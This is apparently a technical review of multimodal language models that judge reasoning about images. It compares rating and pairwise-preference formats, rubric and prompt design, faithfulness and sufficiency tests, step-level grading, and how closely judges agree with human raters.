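# Multimodal language models as judges of reasoning about images: ratings, pairwise preferences and agreement with human raters

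## What a multimodal judge is and why rationales are graded

A multimodal judge is a language model that accepts both images and text and evaluates another system's output. Here that output is a rationale, the written reasoning or explanation that accompanies an answer to a question about an image. The judge either scores one rationale, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two. Researchers use these judges in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive, so a verdict is useful roughly to the extent that it matches the one a person would have given.

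The task underneath is visual question answering. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, defined it: a system receives an image and a question in ordinary language and has to produce an answer. They had ten people answer every question and scored a system by

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1),

where n is the number of those people who gave exactly the system's answer. Three matches earn full marks and two earn two thirds. Exact matching works because about 89% of the answers in the dataset are a single word. They rejected softer measures of word similarity, which tend to lump together words like "left" and "right". The result is cheap and repeatable, and it takes no account of how the system got to its answer.

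That mattered less when a system's whole output was one word. Models now write a chain of thought, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. They found that prompting for such steps made large text models much better at arithmetic and commonsense problems. Vision-language models also write such chains about images, and some of the claims in them are false. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes chains that run to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words).

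### A right answer with a false description

*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) gives an example in which a model is shown a photograph of three Xbox consoles and asked which is the smallest. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small open vision-language model, correctly picks the middle console, but its explanation states that the middle console is larger than the others. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives this response full marks.

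The answer alone does not reveal the problem. The model may have registered the sizes correctly and garbled the explanation, or it may have guessed, since a blind guess among three objects is right a third of the time. This rationale also contradicts itself, so a careful reader could reject it without seeing the photograph. But if the model had written that the middle console is the smallest because it has no disc drive, when the photograph showed one, the rationale would be consistent, and only someone looking at the photograph could find the error. This is the basic reason for wanting a judge that accepts images.

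*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) gave an early indication of how often models choose the right answer but the wrong rationale. It introduced *VCR*, a benchmark of 290,000 questions about film stills, in which a system first picks one of four answers and then, if it was right, one of four rationales. The best model picked the correct answer 65% of the time but got both choices right only 44% of the time, so it chose the wrong rationale for roughly a third of the questions it had answered correctly. People scored 91% on answers and 85% on both.

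Barrios and Jin found a similar mismatch in much newer models. They compared the reasoning steps of 20 models with reference steps, using a sentence encoder (a program that turns sentences into vectors) to decide which steps matched. GPT-5 had the highest answer accuracy, 58%, and a step score of 0.61 out of 1. Gemma3-4B answered under 29% of the questions correctly but had a step score of 0.62. The step score partly measures terseness, because a model loses points for every reference step it leaves out. The references average 11.6 steps and GPT-5 wrote about five, so the similar scores don't show that Gemma reasons as well as GPT-5. Still, the ranking by accuracy clearly differs from the ranking by step score, and a person or model has to read the steps to find out why.

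*VERIFY* (2025) reports that models can reason correctly but reach an incorrect answer, or reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) call the second case a "lucky guess" in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*.

### Why people set the standard, and why models replace them

*VCR* used multiple choice partly to avoid grading free text, because automatic metrics of the time often scored incorrect machine-written text above correct human-written text. But choosing a rationale from four options is a different skill from writing one, and evaluating written rationales requires a person or a model to read them.

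At first, people judged the rationales. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a model to justify its answers about images and scored its explanations by their word overlap with human ones. They added a human evaluation because those scores do not always reflect what people prefer. For each of 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, three people compared its explanation with a human-written one, shown in random order, without being told which was which. They judged the model's explanation better, worse or equivalent, and a verdict counted when at least two of them agreed. This was already a pairwise comparison with ties, years before anyone used a language model as the judge.

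People are the standard in two senses. If a researcher wants to learn which explanation people find more useful, their verdict is the answer, and a judge that disagrees with it is wrong. When the question is whether the middle console really is smaller, their verdict is only evidence. It is usually good evidence, but three raters in a hurry can all be wrong, so a disagreement might be an error by either the judge or the human rater.

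Human raters are expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a text-only study that set the pattern for the field, calls human evaluation the "gold standard" but also "exceptionally slow and costly". Its 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 questions. A model judge can label far more. Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models, some working from text and some from images. Each trace needed a yes or no on nine behaviors and seven kinds of failure, which comes to more than 240,000 labels before counting the rest of the scheme, more than any academic group would pay people to produce.

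They checked the judge by hand on 120 traces, and it agreed with the human labels on 95% of 720 decisions. All 120 traces came from text-only models. The labels for image questions included "visual hallucination", but they list only the question, the correct answer and the model's output as inputs to the judge, not the image. So the 95% agreement is decent evidence that the judge works on text, but very little evidence that it can judge visual reasoning.

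### Where the verdicts go

Multimodal judges are probably most often used to produce comparison tables in research papers. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, uses a language model to score rationales on criteria such as logical consistency and clarity, alongside accuracy. On a set of visual puzzles, Qwen3-VL-Flash answered 89% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 100%, but their scores for conciseness and clarity differed by 54 points.

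Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, rely more heavily on a judge because their main subject is the quality of rationales. Their method makes a vision-language model answer from a short list of statements about the image, such as "pancake, is on, plate", and they needed to show that these statements explain the answer better than the isolated concepts a baseline produces. GPT-5-mini scored each rationale from 1 to 5 on three criteria and also chose between the two methods' rationales, preferring the new method's in more than 90% of comparisons.

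Judges are also used to rank models on leaderboards, the best known of which began with text. Chatbot Arena started with human votes. A visitor asks two anonymous models the same question and picks the better reply. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes an automatic successor built from 500 hard Arena prompts, in which GPT-4 compares each model's reply with a fixed baseline reply. Zheng and colleagues also ran a leaderboard, but they used scores out of 10 for single replies, mainly because scoring is easier to scale.

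Rationales are also graded for training. Reinforcement learning for vision-language models usually gives a reward only for the final answer. Kang and colleagues point out that such a reward can reflect whether a chain ended correctly, but not at which steps the model should have looked at the image again. The console rationale would earn full reward. Rewarding individual steps requires labels for them, and *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists three ways to get them. Human annotators produce good labels but are expensive. Monte Carlo estimation has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how many continuations reach the right answer, but it can still reward lucky guesses because a false step can lead to a correct ending. The third option is a judge that rates each step good, neutral or bad.

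If a judge overrates confident but false descriptions, a comparison table built on its scores will mislead readers. Training a model on those scores is worse, because the model learns to write more such descriptions.

### From text to images

Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", though they credit several groups with trying it at about the same time. Their judges compared two chatbot replies or scored one, sometimes with a reference answer (a known correct answer). Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the expert raters on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This result did much to make such judges respectable, but it concerns text, and mostly open-ended questions where taste plays a large part.

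*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to images. The researchers gathered 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including charts, mathematics and captioning, and had six models respond. They measured how closely multimodal judges matched human preferences when scoring a response from 1 to 5, choosing between two responses with ties allowed, and ranking a whole batch. The judges agreed with people more closely when comparing pairs than when giving scores. The benchmark covers responses of every kind, including captions, so rationales are only part of it.

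Other groups later trained open models as multimodal critics. In late 2025, *Multi-Crit* (2025) described multimodal judges as widely adopted, with outputs ranging from single scores to pairwise preferences. Judges have since been tested on how well they evaluate reasoning itself. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests them on comparing two chains of thought and on finding the faulty step in a single chain.

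A judge of text can often check a factual claim against the question, a reference answer or its own general knowledge. A judge of reasoning about images also has to interpret the image, because those sources don't establish which console in a particular photograph is the smallest or what else the photograph shows. It may do this no more accurately than the model it is grading.

### The same rationale in two formats

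A pointwise rating is a score given to one rationale on its own. For the console example, the judge would receive the photograph, the question, the chosen answer, the rationale and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes each score level. In Yamaguchi and Nishida's rubric for accuracy about the scene, a 5 means that all the rationale's claims are accurate, a 3 means that some are correct but there are notable inaccuracies, and a 1 means that the description is completely hallucinated or contradictory. The console rationale gets its one decisive claim backwards, so it deserves a 1 or a 2. A 4 would suggest that the judge had graded the answer or the prose instead of the rationale's accuracy.

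A pairwise preference is a verdict on which of two rationales is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. Suppose a second model also picks the middle console and writes, correctly, that it is shorter and narrower than its neighbors. The judge receives the original rationale as A and the new one as B, and it should return B. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons, over many questions, that its rationales win.

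A pairwise preference shows which of two rationales the judge favored, but not whether that rationale is good. The original console rationale may well beat one that describes four consoles and a dog. Scores can miss small differences, as when a judge gives 4 to both a good rationale and a slightly better one. Two scores can be converted into a preference by checking which is higher, as Zheng and colleagues did to compare the formats, but a score can't be recovered from a single preference.

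Yamaguchi and Nishida checked their judge in both formats against two human raters on 100 samples. They report a rank correlation of 0.70 for the scores, where 1 would mean that the judge and raters put the rationales in the same order, and 96% agreement for the preferences. The two numbers are on different scales, so they don't clearly show that preferences work better, and 96% agreement is easier to reach than it looks. If the checked pairs were as lopsided as those in the main experiment, a judge that always chose the new method would have agreed with the raters at least 86% of the time. The printed prompts have slots for the question and the rationales but none for an image, so the check is not evidence about judges that see the image.

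Even a clear result would not show whose judgment the judge reproduces. *Jury Duty* (2026) observes that researchers mostly validate judges against aggregate human agreement without specifying which population they mean to approximate. The choice of population hardly matters when judging the size of a console, but it might matter a lot when judging whether an explanation is clear or complete. We therefore need to ask, for each format and a specified group of raters, when a judge's score or its choice between two rationales can stand in for that of a person looking at the same image.

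## What the judge reads and what counts as good reasoning

Whether a judge can replace a person looking at the image depends first on what its prompt contains. A full prompt for grading a rationale would have eight parts: the image, the question, the system's answer, a reference answer, the rationale, a rubric, a request for analysis and an output format. Published prompts usually leave some of these out, and each omission changes what the score measures.

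### The parts of a prompt

Yamaguchi and Nishida published the prompts they gave GPT-5-mini. The rating prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator of rationales for visual questions, then gives a rubric with three criteria and five described levels for each. "Faithfulness" is the accuracy of the rationale's claims about the scene. "Query-relevance" is whether the rationale lets a reader derive the predicted answer, where a 5 means direct and complete support with nothing irrelevant and a 1 means the rationale is unrelated or misleading. "Coverage" is whether the rationale identifies the key visual evidence, so a vague rationale scores low even if everything in it is true. The prompt then specifies the output format, a block of named values with a score and a brief explanation for each criterion, and ends with slots for the question, the predicted answer and the rationale.

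Query-relevance is scored relative to the predicted answer, so a rationale can earn a 5 for supporting a wrong answer well. If a model picks the left console and explains that it is visibly shorter than the other two, the explanation fully supports the pick, and only the accuracy score should drop. That is a sensible way to grade an explanation of why the model chose its answer, but the preference prompt in the same paper favors evidence that leads to the *correct* answer. The two formats therefore reward slightly different things, and a judge choosing between rationales has to know or work out the correct answer.

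Giving the judge a reference answer removes that burden, but the judge may then grade the answer instead of the reasoning. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the task, the image or other media, the correct answer, and the tested model's answer with its justification. The judge returned one score from 0 to 5. A 5 means a correct answer with a sound justification, a 2 means a partially correct answer with an unreasonable justification, and a 0 means a totally wrong answer. The scale has no level for a fully correct answer with an unreasonable justification, such as the console rationale, so two judges who agree about everything in that rationale could reasonably give it a 2 and a 4.

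In Yamaguchi and Nishida's output format, each score comes before its explanation. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation can't have influenced the score, although a reasoning model such as GPT-5-mini may work through the case before it writes any of the output. *VRPRM* (2025) has its judge write an analysis before it labels anything. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) skip the analysis. They train a model to label steps and read off the probability it assigns to a "+" label, which is much faster but leaves no explanation to check.

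The output format matters because a program has to extract the score from the judge's response, and models sometimes return text that it can't parse. A researcher who records those cases as zeros penalizes the rationale for the judge's formatting errors.

### Replacing the image

Yamaguchi and Nishida's rating template has no slot for the image. Developers often attach images separately from the text, but the paper does not state whether GPT-5-mini received the image this way. This matters a great deal for the accuracy score, because a judge without the image would have to accept any false claim that sounded plausible.

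Some researchers deliberately withhold the image from the judge. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about things that an image or video implies without showing, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Their judge, Claude Opus 5, receives the question, a human-written reference answer, a list of criteria and the candidate answer, and it passes an answer only if every criterion is met. The researchers withhold the image so that the judge only has to compare two texts and doesn't decide for itself what the image shows. Their results support this concern, since Claude Opus 5 answers only 30.5% of the questions correctly when it takes the test itself, compared with 93.1% for people. Judges from three companies agreed with each other on more than 95% of the criteria, but this doesn't measure their agreement with people.

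However, such a judge can't check anything the reference leaves out. Guo and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra on the questions without any image. One question was what process had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the conclusion. The model answered "a flash flood" and cited torn-away banks with exposed roots. It had invented this evidence, but its response happened to match the reference, so the judge passed it. This is tolerable in a benchmark that grades answers, especially as the model passed only 6.6% of the time without images. It would be a serious flaw in grading rationales, where invented evidence is the main thing the judge needs to catch.

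A more detailed substitute gives the judge more to check. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in an image, their attributes and their spatial relations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each model's reasoning with the graph and scored the answer, faithfulness and completeness separately, which avoids the problem with a single merged scale. Four of the nine models tested answered at least 79% of the questions correctly, yet the judge marked the reasoning as unfaithful for more than 39% of their correct answers. Some of those verdicts may be unfair, because a scene graph rarely lists everything and the judge can't use it to confirm a true claim about an unlisted object.

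A judge can also be given the image only for criteria that require it. *OneSearch-VL* (2026), which describes an agent that researches questions about images and video, splits the grading into two calls to the same judge. In the first, the judge uses the written record to check whether the reasoning follows from what the agent's tools returned. In the second, it also receives the images and checks whether the agent identified the right objects. Under the rubric, the judge should not reward length, fluent but unsupported reasoning, or a matching final answer on its own.

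### Scores and win rates for the same rationales

Yamaguchi and Nishida's method allows up to five statements per image, each with an importance score, and the model then answers from these statements without the image. The baseline works the same way but uses up to ten isolated concepts, such as "bacon strips". GPT-5-mini rated both kinds of rationale on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder exam-style questions. The table gives its average scores, baseline first and new method second.

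| Model and benchmark | Faithfulness | Query-relevance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 2.42 → 3.52 | 1.08 → 3.52 | 1.44 → 3.48 |
| Gemma3-12B, GQA | 1.96 → 3.61 | 1.03 → 3.38 | 1.04 → 3.35 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, GQA | 2.33 → 3.22 | 1.14 → 3.13 | 1.39 → 3.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMMU-Pro | 1.79 → 3.10 | 1.26 → 3.62 | 1.31 → 3.10 |
| Gemma3-12B, MMMU-Pro | 1.99 → 2.67 | 1.63 → 3.35 | 1.43 → 2.87 |
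| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | 1.69 → 2.49 | 1.31 → 2.91 | 1.16 → 2.32 |

For the preferences, GPT-5-mini compared the two rationales, shown in random order, on 100 random questions from each benchmark and could answer A, B or tie. The new method's win rate was above 90% in every case.

The new rationales have high win rates but mediocre ratings. InternVL's rationales on MMMU-Pro average 2.49 for faithfulness, about halfway between "mostly inaccurate" and "partially accurate" on the rubric, yet they beat the baseline's more than nine times in ten. They could win this often because the baseline was weak, with relevance scores close to the lowest possible.

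### Four properties of a rationale

"Good reasoning" covers at least four properties, and a rationale can have some of them without the others. A rationale is grounded if its claims match the image, and logically valid if each step follows from the ones before it. It is sufficient if it contains enough to reach the answer, and causally faithful if it determined the model's answer.

Suppose a model says the middle of three consoles is the smallest because it has no disc drive, the other two have one, and a console without a drive is smaller. If the photograph shows a drive in the middle console, the rationale is ungrounded, although the conclusion follows from the premises and a reader could get the answer from the text. If the model says the middle console must be the smallest because it is white, the observation may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A remark that the three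 consoles differ in size could be true and contain no bad inference, but it would be insufficient because it doesn't identify the smallest one.

Suppose the model correctly writes that the middle console is shorter and narrower than its neighbors. The rationale is grounded, valid and sufficient, but the model might still have picked the middle object out of habit and written the explanation to fit. The text would be the same either way, so no judge could tell by reading it, however accurately it perceives the image.

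Researchers don't use these names consistently. Sousa and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the scene graph, which is a form of groundedness. They call a correct answer with unfaithful reasoning a "shortcut", but their judge can't observe how the model reached the answer. *MM-CoT* (2025), a benchmark in which a model picks the one valid chain of reasoning from several plausible ones, tests "causal validity", a property of the chain itself and not of its influence on an answer. Yamaguchi and Nishida describe faithfulness partly in causal terms in their main text, but their printed rubric covers only the accuracy of the claims. The judge's inputs and the rubric's instructions are a safer guide to what a score measures than its name.

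### Answering from the rationale alone

Sufficiency has an unusually direct test. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, gave a judge the question and the rationale but withheld the image and the correct answer. The prompt told the judge to assume nothing about the image that the rationale did not state, to avoid outside knowledge, and to answer the question. If the judge answered correctly, the rationale contained enough information to answer the question. On 300 random questions from each benchmark, the judge's accuracy was mostly close to that of the model that had written the rationales. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, the judge was less accurate than some of the models, apparently because they had left part of their reasoning unwritten.

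Sammani and colleagues also gave the same test to five annotators, who each answered 50 questions from the rationale alone, for 250 in all. The annotators gave the same answer as the judge 83.3% of the time. The judge recovered the vision-language model's answer in 94.3% of cases, compared with 86.2% for the annotators, and was correct in 76.4%, compared with 69.5%. Sammani and colleagues take these results as strong agreement. The gap also suggests that some rationales are sufficient for a language model but not for a person, which matters if the rationales are for people to read. However, only one person answered each question, so carelessness could account for part of the gap.

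The original console rationale would probably fail this test, because a judge told only that the middle console is larger than the others would not name it as the smallest. The rationale about the missing disc drive would pass, because its false premise leads to the right answer. A rationale that states the answer in its last sentence would also pass, since the prompt has no instruction to disregard a stated conclusion. A high score therefore shows that the judge can recover the answer from the text, but not necessarily that the text contains evidence for it.

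In a finer version of the test, the judge labels each sentence of a rationale as supporting yes, no or neither. This time the judge is given the correct answer and told not to assess whether the sentence is true. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions that tests for hallucination, support for the correct answer typically appeared about halfway through a rationale, and the answer was settled about three quarters of the way through.

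### Changing the rationale to see whether the answer changes

To test whether a rationale determined an answer, researchers have to change only the rationale and see what the model answers. Yamaguchi and Nishida did this on GQA, replacing each model's rationales with better ones written by Gemini 3 Flash and, separately, with rationales drawn at random from other questions. If the answer depends on the rationale, the better ones should raise accuracy and the random ones should sharply lower it.

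With Qwen3-VL-8B, Yamaguchi and Nishida's method scored 55.0% with the model's own rationales, 59.3% with Gemini's and 12.4% with random ones. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the model still has the image when it answers, scored 52.0%, 55.7% and 26.1%. Ordinary prompting therefore kept half its accuracy with random rationales, presumably because the model could use the image, while the new method kept less than a quarter. Results for InternVL3.5-8B were similar. Yamaguchi and Nishida conclude that answers from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting depend only weakly on the rationales, but Gemma3-12B's answers depended on them strongly. Its accuracy with ordinary prompting rose from 24.6% with its own rationales to 38.8% with Gemini's, and fell to 4.5% with random ones.

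The large drops for the new method are unsurprising, because its answering stage doesn't receive the image. The test mainly confirms that the design works as intended. Its result is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't show which claim in a particular rationale mattered. Testing that would require editing the claim, for instance by swapping "shorter" and "taller" in the console rationale, and running the model again.

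A judge's rating can't replace this kind of test, as a smaller experiment in the same paper shows. On 100 GQA questions, Yamaguchi and Nishida generated rationales the same way and changed only how the model turned them into an answer. The judge's relevance and coverage scores stayed at 3.52 and 3.48, but its faithfulness score fell from 3.52 to 3.05, which they attribute to a weaker link between rationale and answer. But the judge couldn't observe that link, and the faithfulness rubric covers only claims about the scene, which should not have changed. If any score should have changed, it was relevance, because the predicted answers were different. The drop may be noise, or the new answers may have influenced the judge in some other way, so it isn't good evidence about whether the rationales caused the answers.

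Sammani and colleagues also tested the effect of cutting a rationale short. When they stopped Qwen3-VL-4B after 300 tokens instead of 1,024 and made it answer, its accuracy fell by 11 points on WeMath, a set of mathematics questions, and rose by just under one point on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about spatial perception. The later reasoning evidently contributed to the mathematics answers but seems to have been mostly unnecessary for the perception questions.

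### Step by step or as a whole

A single score for a long rationale does not show where the error is. *V-Rubrics* (2026) makes this point about training, where one number merges a hallucinated chart value, an overlooked condition and an inconsistent inference, although a model would need to fix each differently. The alternative is to grade every step. *MiCEval* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) grades the image description for accuracy, then uses the preceding steps to grade each reasoning step for correctness, relevance and informativeness. Across four models, these step-wise evaluations were closer to human judgments than methods based on text similarity or fine-tuning.

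*MME-CoT* (2025) has the judge divide the rationale into steps, each with one conclusion, and classify each step as an observation about the image, a logical inference or background information. The judge then compares the observations and inferences with a reference solution. A step is a "match" if the reference supports it, "reasonable" if it is valid but absent from the reference, and "wrong" if it is invalid or contradicts the reference. The "reasonable" category is important because most problems have several valid solutions, and a judge that only looked for matches would penalize all but the one in the reference.

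The main test of step-level judges is VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues built from 2,866 solutions to visual mathematics and other exam-style problems. Thirteen university-educated people spent three days labeling 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and they could see the image, the question and the correct answer. A judge has to find every incorrect step, not just the first, because models now sometimes notice a mistake and recover from it.

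The models of early 2025 did poorly at this, mostly because they marked nearly every step as correct. Wang and colleagues measured performance with F1, which is high only when a judge finds most steps of a given kind and mislabels few others as that kind. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 out of 100 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones. Its average, 48.0, was slightly worse than random guessing. GPT-4o averaged 60.3.

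Averaging the two scores is a good choice because about 68% of the non-neutral steps are correct, and a judge that accepted every step would get about 41. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) instead pools all the steps for its overall score on the same benchmark. If that pooled score counts both labels, it equals accuracy, and the same judge would get about 68. The two papers' overall scores are therefore not comparable.

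Step grades often have to be combined back into one score. If a rationale has nine harmless steps graded 1 and one false claim graded 0, on which the answer depends, its average is 0.9 and its minimum is 0. The minimum seems to describe that rationale better, but it also means that a single mistake by the judge can give a good rationale a low score. Wang and colleagues compared ways of combining the grades by having InternVL2.5-8B write eight solutions to each problem and keeping the one that their trained judge scored highest. Accuracy across seven benchmarks was 32.8% without a judge, 41.1% with the average, 40.4% with the minimum and 35.9% with the maximum. The maximum did badly because most solutions contain at least one step that scores close to 1, usually near the beginning.

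A judge trained on nearly the same data to score each solution as a whole trailed the step-level judge by 1.5 points when choosing among eight solutions and by 4.3 when choosing among 128. This is decent evidence that step-level grading helps select correct answers, but weaker evidence about the quality of rationales, since nobody checked whether the chosen solutions were better reasoned. The training labels were also lenient, because a step counted as correct if even one of 16 continuations from it reached the right answer.

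Grading steps one at a time can also miss omissions. Every step in a rationale may be true and valid even though the rationale leaves out the object that determines the answer. To catch this, the judge needs a criterion for the whole rationale, like Yamaguchi and Nishida's coverage, or a list of what a complete rationale should contain. *Genesis* (2026) uses a list, and separately scores the validity of the steps and contradictions between neighboring ones. It matches the response against a reference chain and gives zero for every reference step that has no counterpart in the response. This catches omissions but also penalizes responses that reach the same answer in fewer steps.

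## Rating one rationale at a time

The judge replies to a rating prompt in text, so a program has to extract the score. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, print a typical template for judging text. It asks for feedback based strictly on the rubric, followed by a marker that helps the program locate the score, and then a whole number from 1 to 5. In *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades explanations about images and returns five values in one reply, including a yes or no on the answer, a score from 0 to 5 for how well the explanation is grounded in the image and the prompt, and another score that penalizes needless length.

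### Three ways to read a score

A language model produces a number the same way it produces a word. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one. When the next token is the score, a judge might assign a probability of 60% to "4" and split the rest between "3" and "5".

The usual practice is to take whatever number the judge writes. If the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, the same prompt should give the same score every time. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the score varies between runs, and a researcher can run the judge several times and take the mean. It is also possible to skip the sampling, read the probabilities directly and compute the expected score,

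s = Σ k · p(k),

where k runs over the levels of the scale and p(k) is the probability of level k, rescaled to add up to 1 if some probability falls on other tokens.

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to scores of 3, 4 and 5. Its expected score is 0.6 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 4.0. A second judge reads the same rationale and assigns 0.7 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, for an expected score of 2.8 + 1.5 = 4.3. Both judges would print 4, the most probable score for each. The same can happen when one judge rates two rationales, where it matters more because the tied scores hide the difference between them.

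The mean of repeated runs approaches the expected score slowly. With five runs, its typical error is about 0.28 for the first set of probabilities and 0.20 for the second, so it would often fail to reveal a difference of 0.3. About 60 runs of each would bring the typical error in the difference down to 0.1.

The expected score needs only one call, but it works best if the judge writes the number straight away. If the judge writes an analysis first, the probabilities depend on it, and once the judge has argued for a 4, nearly all of the probability will often be on 4. Repeated runs also capture how much the analysis varies.

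Reading the probabilities of a judge's scores also poses practical problems. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges of images, uses the probabilities of the five score tokens. Its program must first find the digit that gives the score, because the judge's analysis may contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so any score not among them received a fixed probability of 0.00001.

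### How much the reading matters

Yamauchi and colleagues compared a judge's greedy score with several ways of combining five sampled scores on BiGGen Bench, a collection of text tasks with hand-written criteria. For GPT-4o, the correlation with human scores was 0.635 for the greedy score, 0.647 for the most common of the five samples, 0.648 for their median and 0.666 for their mean. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, using the mean instead of the greedy score raised the correlation from 0.593 to 0.641. The mean probably does best because it reflects how the samples are split between neighboring scores. For example, three 4s and two 5s have a mean of 4.4 but a median of 4.

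They also tested whether the judge should write an analysis before scoring. The analysis made almost no difference when the prompt included a rubric and a reference answer (0.666 with the analysis and 0.664 without), but it helped when they removed both (0.487 with the analysis and 0.422 without).

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested the expected score, again on text. They checked whether a judge gave the better of two responses a higher score (on ten benchmarks), whether its scores correlated with existing ratings (on seven sets, some by people and some by GPT-4), and whether it ranked 22 models' responses in the same order as GPT-5-mini did. The table shows averages for the written score on a ten-point scale, then for the expected score.

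| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation, 22 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.29 | 0.40 → −0.15 |

For the first three judges, the expected score ranked responses clearly better than the written score did, but matched ratings no better. This makes sense if it helps mainly by separating responses that would otherwise tie. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between written scores at random, which gives the correct verdict half the time on average.

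Qwen3 14B got much worse. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to badly calibrated probabilities, and they recovered a useful score by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations instead. A simpler possible cause is that some models write a 10 as a "1" followed by a "0", so a program that reads only the first token would count a perfect score as the worst one. A scale that stops at 5 avoids this. Prometheus, a small model trained as a judge, failed the test completely because it did not reply with a bare number. The expected score is useful, but anyone using it should first check it against some human ratings for the particular judge.

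The written score changes between runs. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten scores for each response from 12 judges. For the most stable judges, 70–80% of the scores matched the judge's most common score for that response, compared with 40–50% for the least stable. Greedy decoding hides this variation without reducing the judge's uncertainty, a result that *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) calls "fixed randomness". Some work on images already averages scores across runs. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), which has models score charts and other visualizations from 1 to 5, runs each judge three times and takes the mean.

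### What a rating offers

A rating is supposed to have an absolute meaning. If the rubric reserves 4 and 5 for rationales that describe the image accurately, a researcher selecting training data, for example, can discard everything rated below 4. Preferences can't be used this way because they are relative.

Rating also requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison. Comparing eight models on 500 questions takes 4,000 ratings, while comparing every pair of models on every question takes 14,000 preferences. Adding a ninth model requires another 500 ratings or another 4,000 preferences.

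Separate scores for each criterion can also show what is wrong with a rationale. The original console rationale, for example, might earn a 5 for clarity and a 1 for groundedness. A judge can return all the scores in one call, but *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, recommends assessing each criterion separately because an anomalous score on one can distort the others. The extra calls reduce the savings.

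### Crowding and ties

Judges tend to score near the top of an absolute scale, which makes the scale less useful. Girrbach and colleagues took 5,000 prompts, each with a response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected, and had the judges score every response on its own. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. They attribute this to most responses seeming strong when the judge has no other response to show what is missing. Chen and colleagues also found clustered scores among judges of images.

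When scores cluster at a few values, many pairs tie. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave GPT-4's preferred response a higher score than the alternative in 50.1% of pairs, a lower score in 7.4%, and an equal score in 42.5%. Its agreement with GPT-4 is therefore 92.6% if ties count as agreement and 50.1% if they count as failures.

The obvious way to reduce ties is to use a longer scale. With ten levels, Llama's ties fell to 27.1% of pairs. Its correct verdicts rose by 11.1 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so the extra levels carried information. InternLM2.5 20B's ties fell from 69.0% to 33.8%, but its correct verdicts rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8. For this model, the extra levels apparently added no information and broke ties no better than chance.

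### Scale length and described levels

Recent tests of scale length disagree, partly because they vary different things. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 text items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher, even when both rank the items in the same order. The correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

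They conclude that 0–5 works best, but the difference between 0–5 and 0–100 is very small for 150 items, and 0–10 came first on one of the six benchmarks. They also allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could answer 3.7 out of 5. Their experiment therefore tests the range of the numbers and provides little evidence about how many levels a judge needs.

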